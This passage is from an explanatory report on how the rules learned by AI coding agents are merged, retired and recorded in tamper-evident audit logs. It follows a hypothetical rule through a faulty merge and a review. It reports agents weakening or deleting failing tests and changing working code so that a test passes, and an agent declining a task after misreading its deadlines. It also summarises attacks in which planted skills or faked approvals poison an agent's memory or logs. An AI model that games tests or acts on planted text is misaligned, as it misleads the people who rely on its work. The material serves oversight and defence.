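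*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a team of coding agents proposes rules for working together, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. Each rule has a trigger, a scope and the roles responsible for following it. The researchers tested a set of these rules by giving it to new agents working on a different product. The agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4 per cent of cases without the rules, 34.6 per cent when they received the rules as text, and 41.2 per cent when software also put the rules into effect. These results extend the tested scope of the whole set to a new product and new agents, but they do not show which individual rules carried over, and they measure software quality rather than safety.

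### How reuse widens a rule

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, concludes that harmless information can become unsafe through reuse when a system keeps it for longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than the original conditions justified. In one example, an agent stores three notes saying that a user prefers short answers in a particular project. If a summary of the notes leaves out the project, the agent applies the preference to everything the user does. If the summary also leaves out the agent's uncertainty, the agent treats a guess as a rule.

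R-17 could widen in the same ways:

- **Longer persistence:** The rule stays active after the team replaces its whole set of tests.
- **More authority:** The operator turns the rule from advice into enforcement, so the agent can no longer make allowances for an unusual case.
- **Wider scope:** The operator copies the rule to a team whose tests compare a web page with a saved picture of it. Those developers expect agents to update the picture whenever the design changes.

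These changes leave the rule's wording the same, so a hash of the wording would still match. A reviewer could detect them only if the record had separate entries for the rule's period, authority and scope.

Entries that software can read may also work better than a written description. The survey reports an experiment with AuthMem-Bench, which tests whether agents remember what they are allowed to do with stored information. When the memory system kept these permissions as labels, the share of unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero over 350 pairs of cases, and success on permitted tasks barely changed. Describing the source in ordinary language reduced unauthorised actions but did not eliminate them. The experiment tested memories, not safety rules, but an exception stated only in a rule's text could get lost in a similar way.

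### The merge of 1 June

On 1 June 2026, the rule system merges R-17 with R-22, a similar rule from another project: "do not skip or delete a failing test". Systems such as AgentGuard also merge similar rules to keep the list short. The result is R-17, version 2: "do not change, skip or delete a failing test". Like R-22, the merged rule has no exceptions.

| Action | R-17, version 1 | R-22 | R-17, version 2 |
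|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken a test to hide a bug | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Delete a failing test | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Correct a test at the user's request | Allowed | Not covered | Forbidden |

Version 2 forbids requested test corrections, which neither old rule did. Ding and colleagues list "scope non-expansion" among the properties a system should preserve as it updates stored information. A program could check for it by looking for actions that the merged rule forbids but both old rules permitted. In a format like VEPA's, where every field takes its values from a fixed list, the program could check every possible action. It would find the requested test corrections and could refer the merger to a person.

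Carrying over the evidence for the old rules could hide the problem. Suppose R-17 had 20 supporting cases, R-22 had 15, and neither had any contradictions. If the system added the counts, version 2 would start with 35 supporting cases and a median estimated error rate of about 2 per cent. Suppose the logs also contain four user-requested test corrections that reviewers labelled as acceptable. These did not count against version 1 because its exception covered them. If the system instead rescored version 2 on all the old cases, as VEPA does after any change of wording, it would find four contradictions. The estimate would rise to about 12 per cent, and the rule would fail a 5 per cent limit.

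Version 2 therefore needs its own verification, as it would under RELIC, which requires an amendment to go through the same validation and approval as a new rule. The record for version 2 should link to both old rules and list the exception as removed. It should not carry over the "passed" result from version 1. FGSE found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, which is another reason to retest a merged rule.

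### When the original failure stops happening

A rule can also become unnecessary while its wording stays the same. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of work in a personal repository containing job applications, language study and household administration. Three AI agent tools edited it every day under one set of rules. The log lists 118 failures, 48 of which were outdated statements in the documentation. Of the 118 failures, 23 led to a written rule and 38 to executable code. In the other 57 cases, someone only corrected the document or record.

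The text of the rules grew from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366 in under three weeks. A manual edit cut it by about a third, but it had grown back to 15,122 words by the end of the study. The system had no automatic way to retire old rules.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five of the failures to find out whether their fixes were still needed. Each replay used two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

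| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check before saving | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before saving | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved work with a Git reset command | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
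| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure did not occur even without the fix. Only the replay about reversed decisions is direct evidence that the agent could do without a rule, because the agent faced the original situation without the written rule and avoided the mistake. In the cover-letter replay, both copies still contained a written ban on em-dashes, so the result shows only that the agent did not also need the automatic check. In the Git replay, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so there was nothing for the block to stop.

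The results come from one repository, with three runs per condition. The repository's owner wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay. The original failures involved other models. The newer model may be better, or the reconstructed task may have lacked whatever triggered the mistake. Even the clearest difference, three failures in three runs compared with none in two, could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.10).

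The fifth replay failed because another rule applied. Agents in this repository must stop and ask before doing optional work when a deadline is close. The replay used an older copy of the repository, but the agent read the current date from the computer, so the old deadlines looked imminent. It declined the task in all six runs. Replaying an old failure therefore requires reproducing the date as well as the files.

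Tests on older models suggest that the need for a rule depends on the model. Without the automatic check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved a cover letter with an em-dash in one of three runs. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted a letter with an em-dash while the check was active, and the check caught it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used no em-dashes in a combined 12 drafts.

A rule may also have no effect on a model that does need help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the length of a task in two of three runs without the written rule about estimates and in two of three with it. If the researcher had tested only with the rule, they could not have told whether it was useless or had prevented some mistakes.

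Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the model version that prompted each rule and a date for retesting the rule. When the operator changes models, software can use the recorded version to find every rule that needs a new test. The retest date also covers unannounced changes, such as a provider's update to a hosted model or a gradual change in how a team writes its tests. For R-17, the entries might name both the old and the new model and set a retest for 9 September 2026 or the next model change, whichever comes first.

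### Why a few clean runs do not justify deleting a rule

Three runs without a failure are very little evidence. The formula from the discussion of VEPA gives a 95th percentile of about 53 per cent for the failure rate after three successes and no failures. An agent that makes the mistake in half of all runs still has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding it three times in a row.

This matters most for rare but severe harm. Suppose an agent wipes a developer's unsaved work in one task out of every 1,000. Three test runs would show no failure 99.7 per cent of the time. The team would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The 30 replay sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 3,000 similar runs would take about 17 hours and cost about $355. A team might do that for its most important rule, but probably not for hundreds of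 rules after every change of model.

The team should also compare the harm with the time spent on unnecessary interruptions if the rule is kept. If the lost work would take eight hours to redo, the average loss is about 29 seconds per task. If the rule interrupts one task in 200 unnecessarily and each interruption takes ten minutes, it adds an average of 3 seconds per task. In that case the rule is worth keeping, even though the harm would almost never occur in three test runs.

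Logs from everyday use can differ from replay results. In the case study, the code that blocked dangerous commands did nothing in the Git replay, but it stopped 13 of 19 attempts to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite shared project history during about three and a half weeks of ordinary sessions. The agents were still trying risky commands, and the replay had covered only one of those commands.

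Another way to test a block is to give it the forbidden command directly, without waiting for an agent to make the mistake. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that the block on the Git reset command failed if the agent put certain options before the word "reset". Testing several versions of the command could have exposed this gap, whereas more runs with a careful agent would not have.

If a team suspects that an enforced rule is obsolete, it can make the rule advisory before deleting it. The software could keep logging each action that the old rule would have blocked. After a few months, the team would know how often the situation covered by the rule still arises and what the agent does in it. If a failure could cause severe harm, though, the team might decide that even one during the trial would be unacceptable.

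### Four ways to end a rule

A rule can end on a fixed date, after a failed re-test, after too many contradictions, or because a person withdraws it. Each method works best in different circumstances:

| Method | Works best for | Main weakness | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Temporary conditions, such as a fault in one version of a tool | Protection can lapse while the danger remains | The end date and who set it |
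| Re-test after a model change | Mistakes that depend on the model | A few runs will miss a rare failure | The models, test cases and results |
| Removal after contradictions | Rules that block legitimate work | Successful blocks may produce no feedback | The cases for and against |
| Human withdrawal | Urgent mistakes and changes of policy | Someone has to notice the problem | The person, time and reason |

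A system that removes rules after contradictions can discard a good rule if it counts only complaints. Suppose R-17 blocks 30 edits, 27 of which would have weakened a test, and developers complain about the other three. The system would have three contradictions and no supporting cases, even though the rule was right 90 per cent of the time. To find the supporting cases, people would need to review a sample of the blocked edits, including those that nobody complained about.

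An expiry date is safer if it triggers a review. If R-17 stopped applying on 9 September, agents could weaken tests the next day without anyone having decided to allow it. Automatic expiry is more reasonable for a temporary problem, such as a tool that crashes on one kind of file until its next release.

STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, is a useful precedent. A STIX indicator describes a sign of an attack, such as traffic to an internet address that criminals use. It can go out of date because the address may later belong to an innocent company. Every indicator must therefore have a "valid_from" time and can also have a "valid_until" time. A separate "revoked" field shows whether the indicator's creator has withdrawn it.

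Separate fields are useful because expiry and revocation mean different things. An expired indicator may have been correct throughout its period, whereas a revoked one is no longer endorsed by its creator. A reviewer of R-17 would want the same distinction, because they would draw different conclusions about past decisions if the rule had been mistaken than if it had only expired.

STIX would not cover everything a learned rule needs. Revocation in STIX is permanent, so the revocation field could not represent a rule that VEPA suspends and later restores. The validity fields contain only times, so they could not specify that R-17 expires when the operator changes the agent's model, even though the rule might stop being useful then.

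### What happens to the old version

When a new version of a rule takes effect, the old one needs a status that shows what stage it reached and whether anyone may still use it. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a general model for tracking the parts of an agent system, such as its prompts, tools and policies. Any change to a part creates a new revision and leaves the old one unchanged. Each revision moves through the states draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived, in that order, and can never move back.

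Under this model, version 1 of R-17 would be a draft on 4 March, validated on 6 March and released on 9 March, once someone had approved it. On 1 June, version 1 would be deprecated and version 2 released. If the team later wanted the exception back, it would have to create version 3, even if the wording was identical to version 1, because version 1 could not return to the released state. A reviewer could then tell decisions made in April from those made after the exception returned.

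A temporary suspension needs a different field, because a suspended version might come back into use. ACM has a separate eligibility status, which shows whether anyone may currently use a revision. A suspended rule could therefore remain released but ineligible. Eligibility can depend on test results and supporting evidence as well as the revision's state, but each organisation must decide how to combine these factors.

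A change can also affect work already in progress. Suppose an agent starts correcting a test at a user's request on the morning of 1 June, and version 2 takes effect before it saves the edit. With the approach in Janus, the agent would finish under the rules that applied when it started. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) instead proposes a system in which agents may prepare actions but only a central service can carry them out. Each proposed action comes with a list of the policies, model, tools and verifiers it depends on. Just before acting, the service compares this list with the current versions. If a relevant item has changed, the service rejects the work and the agent starts again.

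When a rule changes, work that doesn't depend on it can continue. In one of Salas's simulated cases, the tax standard changes while a company is approving a new supplier. The system has to repeat the tax check but keeps the result of the legal check.

Whether an agent should finish its run under version 1 or restart under version 2 depends on why the rule changed. If version 2 had closed a dangerous loophole, an agent that finished under version 1 could still do harm. But version 2 contains a mistake, so a restart would make the agent abandon a legitimate correction. The operator should make this choice for each change and record it, so that a reviewer can tell which version should have governed a run that began before the change.

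### Rules derived from a withdrawn rule

Suppose the operator withdrew version 2. By then, a proposer might have used it to write R-31, which forbids another agent to change documentation examples that fail to run. A summary for new agents might also contain the sentence "failing tests are off limits". Neither mentions R-17, so both would stay in use after the withdrawal.

Two studies of attacks show that such copies can outlast the originals. Chen and colleagues describe SkillJack, an attack in which an agent turns planted records into a reusable skill. After researchers deleted the original records, 80 per cent of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded. EVOMAL describes a test in which researchers planted eight malicious skills, let agents write new skills by imitation, and then removed the originals. By the fifth round, agents using Qwen3 were still writing and storing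 skills with the malicious pattern in 68 per cent of tasks. With two other models, the pattern disappeared at once. An honest mistake, such as the lost exception in R-17, could also spread by this kind of copying.

ACM includes a method for finding what a change might affect. The system marks the changed revision and every revision that depends on it, directly or through other revisions. A mark means only that the item needs another look. The type of link determines whether a marked item needs a warning, may become ineligible until someone reassesses it, or can be left alone.

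This method might not reach R-31, because Quessadda-Vial keeps the record of where each revision came from separate from the dependencies the system follows. R-31 came from R-17 but can work without it, so someone would also have to record the link as a dependency for the method to be sure of reaching it. For learned rules, a "derived from" link should always trigger a review.

The review should not automatically delete every derived rule. R-31 may have its own evidence, such as a run in which an agent changed a correct example to hide an error. If so, the team could keep R-31 and add an exception for requested corrections. If R-17 was its only support, the team should test R-31 again or withdraw it.

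Withdrawing a merged rule can also remove protection that the team still wants. Version 2 replaced both earlier rules, so without it nothing would stop an agent from weakening or deleting a test. The operator would need to activate a corrected version at the same time. To write it, the team would need the wording and evidence of both R-17, version 1, and R-22. RELIC allows this kind of recovery because retiring a rule disables it but preserves its history.

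A team cannot find every copy of a rule by following links alone, because a summary can paraphrase the rule without naming its source. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a report on each withdrawal that lists the derived items someone checked, the tests they ran and any places they could not inspect. For R-17, the team could ask each agent that had used the rule to correct a faulty test. If an agent refused, the team would know to look for a surviving copy in its instructions or memory.

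## How can a reader tell that a record was altered or is missing?

A reviewer can rely on R-17's audit record only if it has four properties, and each needs a different kind of support:

| Property | What helps to establish it | How R-17's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the entry | A hash chain with outside checkpoints | Someone changes which model the team tested |
| The entry came from the party it names | A digital signature | Someone enters a colleague's name as the approver |
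| The entry is true | Evidence from an independent source | The test program signs a wrong result |
| No entry is missing | A list of the entries that should exist | Nobody logs the activation |

### A hash chain for R-17

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are made up, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
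|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March: R-17, version 1, proposed | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 6 March: R-17 verified on the new model | 3fa1 | 7c02 |
| 3 | 9 March: R-17 activated | 7c02 | e95b |

The system computes each entry's hash from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so the hash of entry 3 also depends on every entry before it.

Suppose that after the clock error is discovered on 12 March, someone changes "new model" to "old model" in entry 2 to hide that the team tested R-17 on the wrong model. The hash of the edited entry is 19d8, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, 7c02. A program that recomputes the hashes would find the mismatch.

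The end of the chain is less secure. Because nothing follows the last entry, someone could change it and recompute its hash without causing a mismatch. They could also delete it, so if it recorded R-17's withdrawal, deleting it would make the rule seem active.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested tamper detection by editing or deleting events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log of agents' actions. A hash chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final event.

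### What stops someone from rebuilding the chain

Anyone who controls the whole chain can forge a consistent version of it. After changing entry 2, they would put its new hash, 19d8, into entry 3 and recompute entry 3's hash, and every hash would match again. Signatures, separate copies and published checkpoints make this harder.

If the test program signs entry 2, someone who can edit the file but doesn't have the program's secret key cannot sign the altered version. This protects the record from an agent or developer who gains access to the file, but not from an operator who holds the key. The proposer, the verifier and any human approver also need separate keys, because a reader could not tell from a shared key which of them made an entry. For approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since anyone could type a name into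 a text field.

A second party can keep a copy of the record. If an outside auditor received all three entries on 9 March and the operator rebuilt the chain on 12 March, the rebuilt chain would not match the auditor's copy. The auditor could instead keep only the latest hash, e95b. That would be enough to detect the change, but not to recover the original wording.

The operator can also publish the latest hash as a checkpoint in a place where the operator cannot later change it, or have a time-stamping authority sign it. A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. A nightly checkpoint on 6 March would cover entry 2, but if checkpoints were monthly, the operator could alter entry 2 on 12 March and publish the hash of the altered chain on 31 March, leaving no sign of the change.

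The Agent Flight Recorder publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The researchers estimate that publishing one checkpoint for every 100 events would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They consider this worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. If R-17's operator and reviewers already accept the same auditor, keeping a copy with that auditor is simpler.

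None of these measures makes new entries trustworthy after an attacker takes over the logging machine. Schneier and Kelsey designed a protected log for machines that an attacker might take over, and they guarantee only the entries made before the takeover. If an attacker took over R-17's rule system on 8 March, a reviewer could still rely on the checkpoint from 6 March, but the activation entry of 9 March might be false. She also might not know when the attack began.

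### Proofs from an append-only log

A reviewer checking R-17's entries against a later checkpoint would need every entry in between, including those for other rules. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a log that avoids this. It is designed for public logs of website certificates, which browsers use to help confirm that they have reached the right site. According to the specification, the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

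The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root along with the time and the number of entries. In this tree of seven entries, entry 4 is R-17's verification:

```
               root
             /      \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
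       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     |   | |   |  |   |   |
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the reviewer receives the entry and the hashes *c*, *g* and *l*, then takes four steps:

1. She hashes the entry to get *d*.
2. She combines *c* and *d* to get *h*.
3. She combines *g* and *h* to get *k*.
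4. She combines *k* and *l* and compares the result with the signed root.

If anyone had altered the entry, the result would not match. The proof needs three hashes here and about 20 in a log of a million entries. The operator can also use it to show that R-17's entry is in the log without revealing the entries for other rules.

A **consistency proof** shows that a newer log still contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had four entries on the evening of 6 March, and the reviewer saved its root, *k*. By 9 March, it has seven. The proof is the hash *l*. The reviewer combines it with her saved *k* and gets the new root, so the first four entries must be the same. If the operator had changed entry 4 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would no longer produce *k*, and the operator would have no practical way to find a replacement for *l* that made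 the roots match.

These proofs help only if someone asks for them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach rely on auditors to demand proof that an untrusted log still contains its entries and is consistent with its earlier versions. A reviewer who arrives a year later needs an old root hash that she or someone else saved.

RFC 9162 also requires the log to return a signed receipt for each entry it accepts. The receipt commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a fixed time. If the test program kept its receipt for R-17's verification and the entry never appeared in the log, the receipt would be evidence that the operator broke that commitment.

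A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing an auditor one that records a test of R-17 on the old model and showing developers another that records the test on the new model. Each log would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. The auditor and developers could expose the deception by comparing the signed roots they had received. Public checkpoints can also expose it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created conflicting versions of a log at ten positions, their system detected all of them with published checkpoints and none without.

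### A working audit trail

Ojewale and colleagues have published a small Python library that implements part of the audit trail they propose. The proposal gives every event the same core fields, which could hold R-17's verification as follows:

| Field | Hypothetical value for R-17 |
|---|---|
| event_id, timestamp | A unique number, and the time on 6 March |
| system, actor | The rule system, and test program 2.3 |
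| event_type | Rule verified |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | The new model, the 40 test tasks, and the coding agent |
| details | R-17, version 1, with its test results |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | 3fa1 and 7c02 |
| sig (optional) | The test program's signature |

The library stores each event as one line in a text file. It uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to compute each hash from the event and the previous hash. The first event has the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A function called verify_log recomputes the chain and returns true or false, along with the number of events it checked and the position of the first mismatch.

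Replaying a chain that has no outside checkpoint can't show whether someone has removed events from the end of the log. If someone deleted R-17's withdrawal from the end of the file, verify_log would still return true. The event count would be one lower, but only a reviewer who already knew the correct count would notice. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too strong for a chain of this kind.

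The library's stored entries, as described, have no signatures. Its approval tool prompts for the name of the person responsible for a decision, but anyone who can run the tool could enter someone else's name. An operator could add signatures and outside checkpoints, which the wider proposal allows. The operator would also need to add encryption and access controls for sensitive entries, and a field for the rule's identifier and version, because the core fields identify only models, datasets and deployments.

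### What to record when an agent writes to memory

Some learned rules reach an agent through its memory, and the agent may have written them there itself. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a hash-chained record for every such write. The record is made by the software around the model, because the model may misreport what it read. It contains:

- identifiers and hashes of the pieces of text from which the memory came;
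- labels for how trustworthy and how sensitive those pieces are;
- a label for how much authority the new memory should have;
- the result of any check;
- the identity of the writer.

Suppose an agent reads "never change a failing test" on a web page and saves it as a rule. A hash chain would show whether the rule's wording was later changed, but not where the rule came from. A reviewer could see from the source label that it came from an outside page rather than from a user or a failed run.

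Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of which had planted faults. In one kind of fault, the agent reused an old approval after its work had been rolled back to an earlier state. A program that traced the full records backwards found the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs. It found the step in 16.7 per cent when it had only a log of tool calls, and in 48.3 per cent when the records lacked the fields that link each piece of text to its sources. The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to expose, so the method may do worse on failures in everyday use.

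### What the protection costs

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests with simulated agents, hash-chained action logs took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event. Ordinary logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the hash-chained logs added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Shah and Kathrotia report the totals as the added time and storage.

Other measured overheads are similarly small. On 38 events from real coding runs, the Agent Flight Recorder added about 14 microseconds to ordinary logging. For about one event in 100, it took around 30 milliseconds to close a batch and sign a checkpoint, but a working system could submit the checkpoint in the background. Shah and Kathrotia's own software took 15.2 microseconds and 504 bytes to record a memory write.

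At 512 bytes per entry, a record of 20 entries for R-17 would take up about 10 kilobytes, not counting the raw logs, so storage is a poor reason to leave out a hash chain. However, at 48 microseconds per event, a forger could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute, so even a long chain still needs an outside checkpoint.

### How a signed entry can be false

A valid signature can protect a false statement, such as a date from a fast clock or a failure that a proposer invented.

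An attacker can also introduce false evidence without touching the log or stealing a key. A web page or a tool's output might contain text that looks like a user's approval or a label from a trusted source. If the logging software accepts this text as genuine, it will sign the false information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by linking each tool result to the call that produced it, instead of trusting the origin stated in the text.

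The risk is greater when a language model fills in part of the entry, because the planted text may also influence the model. This is another reason to keep the model's prompt and output.

To check whether an entry is true, a reviewer needs evidence that the signer does not control. For example, she could compare R-17's test results with the model provider's usage records. If the provider had no record of any calls on 6 March, she would have strong reason to doubt that the tests took place. She could then use the signature to identify whose key had signed the result.

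### Which entries should exist

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote. If the rule system activated R-17 without logging it, the other entries would still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives every event. A reviewer can identify a missing entry only if she knows it should exist.

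In *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that an organisation decide in advance which records each action requires, who must supply them and when they are due. The requirements depend on what happened. In the paper's example, four records are due if a system refuses a request to disable an account, and seven if it sends the request on and the action is attempted.

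For R-17, the operator might require entries for a proposal, a verification result and then either a rejection or an activation. An activated rule might also need a report on the edits it blocked, due within 30 days. A reviewer who found no activation entry would need to see the rejection entry before concluding that the team had rejected R-17, because the activation entry might be missing.

R-17 became active on 9 March, so its report would be due on 8 April. If the reviewer checked on 10 April, she could reach one of three results:

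| What she finds on 10 April | Result |
|---|---|
| Every required record, including the report | Complete within the stated scope |
| No report, after searching everywhere it could be | Incomplete |
| All the other records but no report, after searching only one of two archives | Unknown |

If the report arrived on 15 April, it would complete the record but still be late. The result from 10 April would remain correct for that date. A date of 7 April on the report would not prove that it had arrived on time, so the archive needs to log when it receives each record.

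Wu and colleagues use only constructed examples and stress that the result depends on the declared requirements. If the operator did not require a verification result, the record of an untested rule could count as complete. The reviewer should therefore examine the requirements before the record. The operator could include a hash of the requirements in a published checkpoint, so that the reviewer could check that nobody had shortened the list after a record went missing.

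A complete record for R-17 also doesn't show whether other rules are missing their records. The reviewer could check for this by comparing the audit records with the list of active rules that the system saves at the start of each run. If R-40 was on the list for a run on 20 April but had no audit record, she would know that its proposal, verification and activation entries were all missing.

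## How would a reviewer use the record when a rule goes wrong?

On 20 June 2026, an engineer changes how his company's software rounds numbers, so that 2.5 becomes 2 instead of 3. An old test still checks for 3, so it fails. He asks the coding agent to correct the test, but version 2 of rule R-17 blocks the edit. A reviewer has to find out whether the rule worked as intended and, if not, what else it has affected.

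### The complete record

The table shows R-17's record as it stands that afternoon, with version 1 for comparison. All entries are hypothetical. In the last column, "system" means a published system for agents stores this kind of information, "borrowed" means the field comes from another kind of record, and "new" means the field is a suggestion without a direct precedent.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 | Origin of the field |
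|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Do not change a failing test, unless the task asks for a test correction | Do not change, skip or delete a failing test | System: AgentGuard, Dai and Wang |
| Hash of the wording | 5b7e | c41d | Borrowed: SLSA |
| Parents | None | R-17, version 1, and R-22 | Borrowed: ACM |
| Evidence | Address and hash of the trace of 2 March, with the lines that show the edit | The evidence of both parents | System: AgentGuard and SafeCoEvo |
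| Times of proposal and activation | 4 March; 9 March, 09:00 UTC | Both 1 June, 11:00 UTC | Borrowed: temporal databases |
| Proposer | The drafting model and its version | Merging program 1.4 | Borrowed: audit trails, Ojewale and colleagues |
| Verifier | Test program 2.3 with the new model, 6 March | Copied from version 1 | Borrowed: SLSA |
| Test result | Gain 0.08; no failures in 16 falsification tasks; loss 0.004 | Copied from version 1 | System: FGSE, Tang and colleagues |
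| Declared scope | Failing tests in any project | The same | System: AgentGuard, for conditions only |
| Tested scope | One coding agent, one repository, 40 tasks | No entry | New |
| Approver | An engineer who read the trace | None: automatic merger | Borrowed: audit trails |
| Effect and status | Blocks edits; replaced on 1 June | Blocks edits; active | System: VEPA, Nguyen and colleagues |
| Triggers | 61 edits blocked | 24 edits blocked | System: MemGuard, as a count of uses |
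| Cases for and against | 20 and 0 | 35 and 0, added from the parents | System: VEPA |

Most of these fields have a precedent, but none of the five rule-learning systems compared earlier keeps all 14.

### Tracing the block of 20 June

A reviewer would first ask much the same questions as for any AI system in use. In a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version was running, which settings applied, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change.

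For R-17, the reviewer can answer the first of these questions from the decision log. The entry for the blocked edit records version 2 and gives the edit's purpose as "test correction", so the engineer's request was parsed correctly. Version 1 would have allowed an edit with that purpose, so the reviewer looks for what changed on 1 June.

She opens the two parent rules and sees that the merger dropped version 1's exception for requested corrections. AgentGuard's conditions for merging rules would probably have prevented this mistake. Dai and Wang let a general rule absorb a specific one only if doing so restricts no additional legitimate work, and they keep the specific rule's exceptions. The merging program in this example had no such conditions, and nobody approved its output.

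There might still have been a good reason to remove the exception, so she reads the original logs. In the trace of 2 March, the agent weakened a correct test without being asked. In the trace behind R-22, an agent deleted a failing test to finish its task sooner. Neither run involved a requested correction, so neither is a reason to forbid one.

Next she examines the verifier's 40 test tasks. Two of them, both falsification tasks, require the agent to correct a test. An agent that obeyed version 2 would fail both, which is 12.5 per cent of the 16 falsification tasks and well above the limit of 5 per cent. The merged rule would have failed the existing tests, but the system never ran them on it and instead copied the result from version 1.

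An integrity check might not reveal the problem, because nobody altered the result of 6 March. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) tested a similar weakness in a system that stores each judgement of an agent's run with its evidence and with identifiers for the task, the run and the checking program. Gao made 48 faulty versions of this evidence. In most of them, the files were intact but no longer matched the task, run or program. A check of the hashes alone accepted 36, while the full check rejected all 48.

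When the checking program no longer matched, Gao's system kept the old judgement readable but did not use it in current reports. R-17's record could work the same way, so that the software shows the 6 March pass only for version 1.

### Correcting the rule and finding other mistakes

The reviewer writes version 3: "do not skip or delete a failing test, and do not change one unless the task asks for a test correction". It forbids only what the two parents forbade. While the tests run, she gives the engineer a waiver, a recorded permission to set a rule aside. Ojewale and colleagues treat waivers as separate events, each with a reason and a scope. This one covers a single test and ends when version 3 becomes active.

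The test program then runs all 40 tasks with the agent's current model. The reviewer also adds some new correction tasks, because she had seen the two old ones before she wrote version 3. In their statistical analysis of FGSE, Tang and colleagues likewise assume that a narrowed lesson is tested on new cases, not those used to narrow it. Version 3 passes that evening, and she approves it.

She still has to find the other edits that version 2 wrongly blocked. The decision log lists 24 blocks since 1 June, and she has a program apply both version 1 and R-22 to each blocked action. In VEPA, evaluating a typical rule takes about a quarter of a millisecond. Nguyen and colleagues call a case a regression if the old rules decided it correctly and the new ones do not.

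The old rules would also have blocked 18 of the 24 edits, so she reads the logs of the other six. One is the engineer's. In four, the developer corrected the test by hand and reported nothing, which explains why version 2 still had no contradictions. In the last, the agent could not correct the outdated test, so it changed working code until the test passed, and that code now needs repair.

The list may still be incomplete, because an agent that had read version 2 in its instructions might have declined a correction without attempting it, and the log would then show no block. So she searches the traces since 1 June for cases where someone asked for a test to be corrected and no edit followed. She also checks R-31, which a proposer derived from version 2.

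### The same review with one field missing

The old wording survives in the table below, so the reviewer could restore the exception in every case. She would lose the answers to other questions:

| Field removed | What she could still find | What she could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | The block, both parents and the missing exception | Did an agent really weaken a correct test, or should the team withdraw R-17 altogether? |
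| Origin time | The wording of each version | Did the check come before or after the merger, and how far back should she search for corrections that agents declined without a block? |
| Verifier identifier | A result marked "passed" | Did anyone test version 2, and on which tasks? |
| Validity scope | What each version forbids | Did anyone intend to cover requested corrections, and in which projects has anyone tested the rule? |

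A missing field can also lead to a wrong answer. Without the verifier identifier, for example, the reviewer might take "passed" to mean that the team tested version 2 and accepted its effect on requested corrections.

In another of Gao's experiments, agents handled customers' product returns in 192 runs, and 187 of the returns met the stated requirements. Gao then withheld necessary information from copies of the records. A simple checker marked all 192 copies as failures, while a checker that first looked for missing information marked them all as unknown. A reviewer should also treat an empty field as unknown, and not take the lack of a recorded test as proof that nobody ran one.

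### What a complete record cannot settle

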